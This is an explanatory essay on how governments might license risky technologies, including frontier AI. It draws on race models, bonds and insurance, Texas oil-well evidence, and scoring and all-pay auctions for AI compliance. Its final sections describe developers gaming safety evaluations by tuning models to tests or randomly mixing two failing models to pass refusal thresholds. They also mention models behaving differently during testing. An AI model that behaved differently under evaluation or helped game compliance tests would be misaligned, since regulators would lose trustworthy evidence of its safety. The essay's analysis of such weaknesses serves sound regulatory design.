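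The firms might agree that neither will pay, which would leave each with 0 instead of -30. But either firm could then break the agreement and buy the licence for just under 10. An agreement with side payments would be harder to break. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, notes that the United States and Russia might have agreed not to pay Ukraine, but that it is hard to imagine them paying countries in the Middle East not to buy.

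A regulator faces a worse problem when only the firm knows how much harm it would do. Jehiel and colleagues prove that if the seller relies on firms' own reports, a firm's chance of winning can't depend on that harm. The harm falls on others, so a dangerous firm will report whatever a safe firm with the same valuation would.

The seller can then account only for the average harm. In their example, two buyers' valuations and the harms they would cause are all equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller does best by selling only if the higher valuation is at least 0.75. The threshold would be 0.5 if there were no harm. A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 can therefore win even if it would cause harm of 1, and a buyer with a valuation of 0.7 will lose even if it would cause harm of only 0.1.

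### Why more entrants can mean less care

Once a government has admitted several firms, they may race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also fits other technologies where finishing first is a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

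Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it takes less care.

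The formulas for the three cases Armstrong and colleagues consider give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| Capability range (*μ*) | Capabilities each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Its own | 3% | 1.3% | 17% |
| 5 | Everyone's | 10% | 22% | 38% |

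Adding teams lowers the risk only when capability varies widely and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With ten teams, stronger teams cut corners too.

The table also suggests that publishing applicants' scores can reduce safety, because firms learn how close their rivals are. When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives 80% safety, but a lead of 0.1 gives only 20%. A qualifying standard that admits only evenly matched firms could therefore make the race more dangerous.

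Besides limiting the number of teams, a government can make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.8. The chance of disaster is 59%. If both teams pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they would mind half as much as a rival's win, the chance falls to 42%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.35, because a disaster, which would leave it with nothing, is less likely. With five teams, the same pledge reduces the risk only from 79% to 67%.

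Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always slows a team down and that each team chooses its level of safety once. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress (UChicago Harris, 2026).

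### How far do rivals push?

Real firms can watch each other and stop developing a technology. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster may permanently end both firms' profits while either is still advancing, but not after both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling. At the ceiling, a firm would want to stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop too. The firms also go at least as far as one of them would if its rival had never started.

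In one example, a firm's progress increases the prize at a rate of 30% a year and also increases the firm's share of it. The hazard rate for a disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. Two competing firms stop after 1.9 to 3.5 years, by which time the chance of a disaster is between 44% and 78%. A firm with no rivals would stop after one year, when the chance of a disaster is 22%.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse two firms but note that the argument for the ceiling also applies to more. If firms share the prize by the same rule, the ceiling corresponds to an 89% chance of disaster with five firms and 92% with ten. Most of the possible increase in risk comes with the second licence, so a government that has already granted two gains little by refusing a third.

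A firm may take time to learn that its rival has stopped. Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that firms discount future profits by 15% a year and the disaster hazard is 30% a year. Each firm would rather stop if the other did too. But if firms take more than about 6.7 years on average to learn of a stop, both may race until a disaster occurs.

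Distrust makes this worse. If the news takes two years on average, and each firm thinks its rival is less than 45% likely to be rational rather than a fanatic that will never stop, both race to disaster. If each puts that chance at 90%, two rational firms have less than a 1% chance of racing forever.

### When do rivals slow down unaided?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research.

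Using the same profit figures as before, suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and that getting ahead of it brings a constant disaster hazard. The firms' behaviour then depends on the size of that hazard:

- *Below 5% a year,* they race. Each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, than it would if both kept pace with safety.
- *Between 5% and 10%,* they may either race or keep to the safe pace. Both prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone.
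- *Above 10%,* racing can't last, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

If safety research advances at 80% of the firms' top speed, the two thresholds fall to 2% and 4%, because the firms then gain less from racing.

Hazards below the first threshold are the worrying ones. At 4% a year, both firms would race, and the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be 55%. Firms restrain themselves only when the danger to their own profits is large enough, and a risk they accept may be far too high for the public.

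Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If firms use new models internally before releasing them, a firm that abandons the safe pace can build a lead before its rival notices. With a hazard of 7% a year, firms can sustain the safe pace as long as this delay is no more than about 4.7 years. At 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators report on internal models, which would shorten the delay.

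### The case for several developers

The same example also gives an argument for a second licence. Suppose a sole licensee's profit also grew by 20% a year at top speed. At a hazard of 7% it would race, because it would keep the whole gain. Two racing firms take profit from each other and gain only 10% a year, so they would give up less profit by slowing down together. They may still race at that hazard, so a second licence helps only if the firms coordinate. They must also be able to resume development after a pause, so that each can punish the other for racing.

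A second developer also lets the regulator compare one firm's claims with another's. As the forecasting tests showed, an ignorant firm can look like an expert when judged alone, but not when judged beside a real expert. A government can compare applicants before it chooses, but if it licenses only one, it can't check that firm's later claims against those of another developer.

Several licences also insure against one bad choice, as NASA found when a SpaceX capsule brought home astronauts whom Boeing had carried up. But extra developers protect the public from failure to deliver, not from disaster. Take the 70% chance of success from the NASA example, and suppose each developer also has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. A second developer then raises the chance of at least one success to 91%, but it also raises the chance of at least one disaster to almost 4%. If the public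 gains nothing from a second success and loses nothing more from a second disaster, the best number of licences is:

| Harm of a disaster, as a multiple of the benefit of success | Licences |
|---|---|
| More than 35 | 0 |
| 10.7 to 35 | 1 |
| 3.3 to 10.7 | 2 |
| 1.0 to 3.3 | 3 |

This table assumes that developers don't race. If a second licence led both firms to cut corners, and each then had a 4% chance of causing a disaster, the second licence would be worthwhile only if the harm were less than 3.6 times the benefit, instead of 10.7 times.

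The last argument concerns the power of a sole developer, which can charge high prices for a very valuable technology and may become too important for the government to discipline. Bova and colleagues cite the concern that a firm with enormous profits might become able to disrupt legal proceedings and so break its pledge to share those profits. The race models can't account for these dangers because they treat any safe win as a success, whatever the winner does afterwards.

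The effect of adding a developer also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, it would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private rivals to be more careful.

### When should there be none?

A government should grant no licences if even the best applicant, working alone, would do more expected harm than good. Strong demand for licences doesn't show that development is worthwhile. In the auction example, both firms bid 40 for a licence even though its sale would leave them and the seller worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Each firm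 would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions a "suicide region".

Granting only one licence doesn't solve the problem if the licensee ignores harm to outsiders. In the *Racing to Ruin* example, a firm with no rivals accepted a 22% chance of disaster because it weighed only its own profits. If a disaster would also cost outsiders more than half the initial value of the firm's business, and profit is the only benefit, the best amount of further development is zero.

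This answer may be temporary. Suppose the technology is ahead of safety by two years of development at top speed. If safety research advances at half that speed, it can catch up during a four-year pause. Whether the public is safe during the pause depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, a halt ends the risk at once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the existing technology remains dangerous until safety catches up.

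A refusal also has to cover everyone who could go ahead. If only one country refuses licences, the unilateralist's curse still applies to the others. One remedy is to pay the most eager government to hold back, as the United States and Russia paid Ukraine to give up its missiles. This works less well for research, because a firm can stop and resume later, whereas a country can destroy its missiles.

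## Can the procedures be combined to cover each other's weaknesses?

A government can combine the procedures. It can use a licensing test to keep out the most dangerous applicants and then choose among the rest by auction, ranking or lottery. It can also make bidders prove they could pay for the damage from an accident, or let them compete on safety as well as price.

### A pass mark before an auction

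In the three-firm example, a plain auction gave the project to C, which had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the regulator first excludes every firm with a risk above 6%, only A and B can bid. B wins because it expects a profit of 120 against A's 100, and the net benefit is 20 instead of the 80 that A would have provided. The risk limit prevents the worst choice, but where riskier firms expect higher profits, the auction still picks the riskiest firm that passes. A limit of 4% would leave only A, which could buy the licence for almost nothing.

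Cave (1989), in *The Conduct of Auctions for Broadcast Franchises*, examined a British government plan for awarding regional television licences, in which a regulator would decide which applicants met a quality threshold and the highest bidder among them would win. Cave warned that strict entry requirements might leave so few bidders that they could easily collude. To counter this, Cave suggested setting a minimum price and perhaps keeping the number of qualifiers secret.

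In Britain's 1991 auction, Central Television evidently guessed that nobody else would bid for the Midlands. It was the only bidder and won with a bid of £2,000 a year, plus a share of its advertising revenue.

Cave also expected some firms to bid too much and then try to negotiate the price down after winning. In the south of England the regulator rejected the highest bid, £59.8 million a year from the existing licence holder, TVS, because it doubted that TVS could pay that much and keep up its service. The licence went to Meridian for £36.5 million. This check works only if the regulator is willing to reject bidders, which the Magnox evaluators were not.

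### Drawing lots among firms that pass

Licensing tests sometimes pass unfit firms, and an auction can make those firms more likely to be chosen. Suppose five fit firms and five unfit ones apply, and the test passes 80% of the fit firms and 10% of the unfit. There is a 41% chance that at least one unfit firm passes. If unfit firms can bid more because they spend less on safety, an unfit firm will win an auction among the firms that pass 41% of the time. An unfit firm will win a lottery among the same firms only about 10% of the time.

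The lottery loses much of this advantage if it attracts many unfit firms. With fifty of them instead of five, it picks an unfit firm more than half the time, though the auction does worse, picking one almost every time. The regulator therefore still needs to charge an application fee and limit each owner to one entry.

Drawing lots also discards what the test shows about the firms that pass. In the three-firm example, a 6% ceiling followed by a lottery yields 50 on average, which is better than the 20 from a ceiling and an auction but worse than the 80 from an accurate ranking.

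### Making bidders prove that they can pay

Poor firms can outbid rich ones for dangerous work because they have less to lose in an accident. The simplest remedy is to exclude bidders whose assets are below a minimum. Ganuza and Gomez point out that this only reduces the problem, since the poorest of the remaining bidders may still have an advantage. The regulator also has to keep checking the winner's assets after the award.

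With a surety bond, a bank or insurer (the surety) guarantees the damages up to a fixed amount. This goes further because the surety examines the firm first and charges more if it is likely to have to pay out. In an auction where the lowest bid wins, a financially weak firm then has to bid higher to cover the charge.

The two contractors in the earlier example each have a production cost of 2, and meeting the legal standard of care, set at its ideal level, costs 0.25. Without a bond, the richer firm bids 2.25 and the penniless one bids 2 and wins. The bond that Ganuza and Gomez recommend would be about 0.27, just large enough that a firm with that much to lose would obey the standard. The penniless firm has nothing to lose and would take no care, so the surety would expect to pay out the whole bond. It would charge the firm about 0.27, raising the firm's bid to about 2.27, and the richer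 firm would win.

This calculation leaves out interest and the profit margin that a court could seize from the penniless firm. The two bids are almost equal once the margin is counted, so the bond removes the penniless firm's advantage and gives the richer firm at most a small one.

The theorem of Burguet and colleagues does not apply to the bond because the surety can check a firm's accounts instead of asking the firm how rich it is. Ganuza and Gomez assume that sureties learn each firm's assets and costs and that competition leaves them no profit. Real sureties know less and charge more, which can exclude fit firms. A safe new company might have to deposit the entire bond in cash. If the bond is 100 million and the company's investors want a 10% return, the deposit costs the company 10 million a year, however careful it is.

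Governments also tend to set bonds too low. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho compared the bonds that 13 US states required for oil and gas wells with the cost of sealing wells whose owners had abandoned them. In 11 of the states, the bonds wouldn't cover the average cost.

### The insurer as a second examiner

Compulsory insurance gives a second organisation, the insurer, a reason to examine each applicant. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who lost customers if they were strict.

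Suppose all three firms in the example must insure against the full harm of 2,000, and insurers know each firm's risk. The premiums are 20 for A, 100 for B and 200 for C. C would lose money, so it stays out, and A wins because it can bid up to 80 and B only up to 20. Partial cover can also be enough for A to win. With cover for 600, the firms could bid up to 94, 90 and 90, and A would win. With cover for only 300, they could bid up to 97, 105 and 120, and C would win.

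If insurers can't tell the firms apart, compulsory insurance can drive out the safest one. A premium based on the average risk would be about 107. Firm A would drop out because it expects a profit of only 100, while Firm C could still bid 43. The premium for B and C would then have to rise to 150, which would drive out B. C alone would face a premium of 200, which it couldn't afford.

Insurers can learn to price common accidents from past claims, but they have little evidence for pricing a disaster that has never happened, and the harm may be more than they can pay. In the United States, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. An insurer whose loss is capped has no financial reason to estimate how far the cost of the worst accident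 would exceed the cap.

### What happened in Texas

The best field evidence on this kind of screening comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made it much harder for drillers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. From March 2002, firms had to obtain a bond or similar cover when they renewed their annual licences. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

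Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects. The figures below come from Boomhower's online appendix to the paper.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | From 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving in a year | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Wells that departing firms abandoned unsealed | From about 16 a month to 3 |
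| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down about 69% |

The firms with the worst environmental records left, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. In the year the rule took effect, the smallest three fifths of firms transferred 12.8% of their high-quality leases to other operators, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after.

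The evidence on firms leaving is stronger than the evidence on blowouts. Boomhower had only statewide blowout figures, so the study can't show which firms improved. The comparison also starts in June 2001, when the law passed, rather than when firms had to comply. Adding Louisiana as a control reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, which is still large. The study can't fully separate better selection from better behaviour, because the firms that stayed had a new reason to be careful.

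Companies can still avoid the cost of sealing an old well by selling it to a firm that will never do so. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied such transfers in Texas and three other states in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. About 8% of wells change hands in a typical year, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a transfer, a well that no longer produces is 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than one that stayed with its owner. Remnant, a company that arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years and left 401 wells behind, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the seller liable until the buyer has a bond for the full cost of sealing the well.

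Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, which a guarantor can easily cover. The Texas results are therefore good evidence that guarantors can screen out bad firms when the harm is modest and common, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

### Bidding on safety as well as price

In a scoring auction, each bidder offers a price and a level of quality, and the highest score under a published formula wins. Yeon-Koo Che analysed this method in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). The advantage of a scoring auction over a pass mark is that the official doesn't have to know what quality costs.

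Suppose each unit of quality is worth 100 to the buyer, and *q* units cost one firm 50*q*² and another 100*q*². If the score is the value of the quality minus the price, the first firm offers one unit and the second offers half a unit, because any more would add more to their costs than to the score. The first firm wins, and the surplus of value over cost is 50. If the official instead sets a pass mark of half a unit and holds an auction on price, the same firm wins but delivers only half a unit, and the surplus falls to 37.5.

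John Asker and Estelle Cantillon proved in *Properties of Scoring Auctions* (2008) that, in theory, buyers do better with scoring auctions than with beauty contests or with price auctions that set a minimum quality. Che found that a buyer who wants the best deal should give quality slightly less weight than it is worth, because this reduces the better firms' profit. This advice suits a buyer of ordinary goods more than a regulator trying to prevent accidents.

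For the three-firm example, the score could be a firm's payment minus the expected harm to outsiders. A can reach a score of 80, B 20 and C -50. A wins, and needs to pay only 40 to match B's best score. A wins as long as the official counts at least 28% of the harm, so the formula doesn't have to be accurate. However, if the official relies on firms' own reports of their risk, C can win with the same lie that worked in the ranking.

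Cave's warning about promises also applies to letting bidders offer their own combinations of price and quality. This is useful only if the official can write the offers into an enforceable contract. Otherwise the winner can drop the expensive part of its offer, and its shareholders may force it to. When offers can't be enforced, Cave preferred an ordinary auction with an entry test.

The form of payment can also discourage quality. Cave calculated that if the government took a third of revenue, a television company that spent an extra £200 million on programmes would need to earn another £300 million to break even. A levy on a reactor company's sales would discourage spending on safety even more, because a safer reactor doesn't sell more electricity.

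### An auction for AI safety

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose combining a pass mark with a contest between AI developers. It works like this:

1. The regulator announces a compliance threshold, a deadline and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits the model. It can't get this money back, whatever happens.
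3. The regulator bars every model below the threshold and clears the others for release.
4. The regulator pairs the cleared models at random, and the more compliant model in each pair wins the reward.

Economists call a contest in which the losers also pay an all-pay auction. The bid here is what the developer spends on compliance.

With only a threshold, every developer would spend just enough to pass. The reward gives them a reason to spend more. Let *p* be the cost of reaching the threshold, *v* the value a developer puts on the reward, and *F*(*v*) the share of rivals who value it less. In equilibrium the developer spends

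*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*) d*z*,

which is always more than *p*.

Suppose the values that developers put on the reward are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The formula becomes *b* = *p* + *v*². A developer who values the reward at 0.3 spends 0.09 more than it needs to pass and wins 60% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. Its expected gain would fall to 0.08 if it spent only 0.04 extra and won 40% of the time, or if it spent 0.16 extra and won 80% of the time.

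Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, compared with a threshold alone. They calculated these figures from two assumed distributions of how much developers value release and the reward, and the figures are closer to the largest gains than to typical ones. They also simulated 100,000 auctions to check that developers couldn't gain by departing from the formula, but they didn't test the auction with real developers.

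The figures also need some correction, because the formula counts as rivals some developers who would stay out. In one of the two cases, if meeting the threshold costs 0.5, a developer with a total value of 0.6, including 0.24 from the reward, would lose 0.06 by taking part, but the formula still counts it as a rival.

The extra participation comes from the money, not the contest. The regulator could pay half the reward to every developer who passes, at the same cost per developer. The developer in the example would then gain 0.15 instead of 0.09, so more developers would take part, but none would have a reason to exceed the threshold.

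*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares subsidies with audits and fines in a model of AI companies and their customers. In the model, subsidies increase both safety spending and profits but need public money. Audits and fines don't need public money, but they reduce profits and so may slow the adoption of AI. The model doesn't include catastrophic risks.

### Can the regulator measure compliance?

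The AI auction works only if the regulator can tell which model is more compliant. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a single score captures compliance, that this score always rises with spending, and that the regulator tests models on the same kind of data as the developers do. They leave designing the tests to future work. They do suggest that developers could give the regulator access to their models, and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest.

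One test of the link between spending and compliance used a program that classifies faces as male or female. Raising the minority group's share of the training pictures from 5% to 50% reduced a standard measure of unfairness between races from 22.6 to 9.4. Collecting more pictures costs money, so in this case spending does improve compliance. But counting a classifier's mistakes is much easier than estimating how likely a frontier model is to help someone cause a disaster.

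Measurement error makes the contest less reliable. If the true gap between two models is half the standard deviation of the error in each score, the better model wins only 64% of the time. A single score can also hide a serious fault. If the threshold is 80, a model that scores 95 for privacy and 65 for resisting misuse by hackers passes, because its average is exactly 80. The reward also gives developers an extra reason to tune their models to the test, as European carmakers did with their cars once taxes depended on their fuel figures.

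Separate thresholds for privacy and hacking would fix the averaging problem, but a developer could pass them by combining two models that each fail. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator who sees only a finite sample of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model must refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 80% of those about weapons. One model refuses 95% of the hacking requests and 70% of the weapons requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer who sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, will refuse 82.5% of both kinds and pass without having improved either model. A regulator who sees only the results cannot reject this developer without also rejecting an honest one whose single model refuses 82.5% of both.

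Singh and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle in their model. If mixing failing models always produces another failing result (and the set of failing results includes its own boundary), the regulator can deter every unfit developer without deterring any fit ones, using an entry fee and licences whose value depends on the evidence. A long checklist usually breaks this condition. The regulator can then treat every possible mixture of failing models as a failure, which keeps out all the unfit developers but also excludes some fit ones. The result also assumes that developers know how their own models will perform and don't behave differently during the test.

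### Licences that grow

A regulator that can't measure the danger in advance can give permission in stages. It might license a small prototype first, then one full-sized plant, then a fleet, and ask for new evidence each time. If the prototype can cause at most a twentieth of the harm of a full disaster, a false approval at that stage is far less serious.

A few years without an accident at the first stage are weak evidence that a firm is safe, as the hedge fund example showed, so the regulator should use that time to inspect the firm and count near misses. As in the sandbox model, it should raise the limit only on the basis of its own findings.

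Some dangers also don't appear at a small scale. Running a reactor at zero power doesn't test whether its cooling system works at full power, and an AI model that only a few trusted partners use may not face a determined attacker.

The prospect of the next stage gives a firm an extra reason to be careful, but that incentive disappears after the last stage. The British television plan dealt with a similar problem by letting companies that had performed well apply for another ten years near the end of a ten-year licence. Cave accepted that this would discourage them from letting standards slip in the final years. But it would also remove competition for the licence and give companies more to gain from winning over the regulator.

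The regulator may also find it hard to refuse approval for the next stage once a firm has spent billions on the first. It can make refusal easier by publishing the criteria for each stage before the first begins, so that the firm and its investors know what they are risking.
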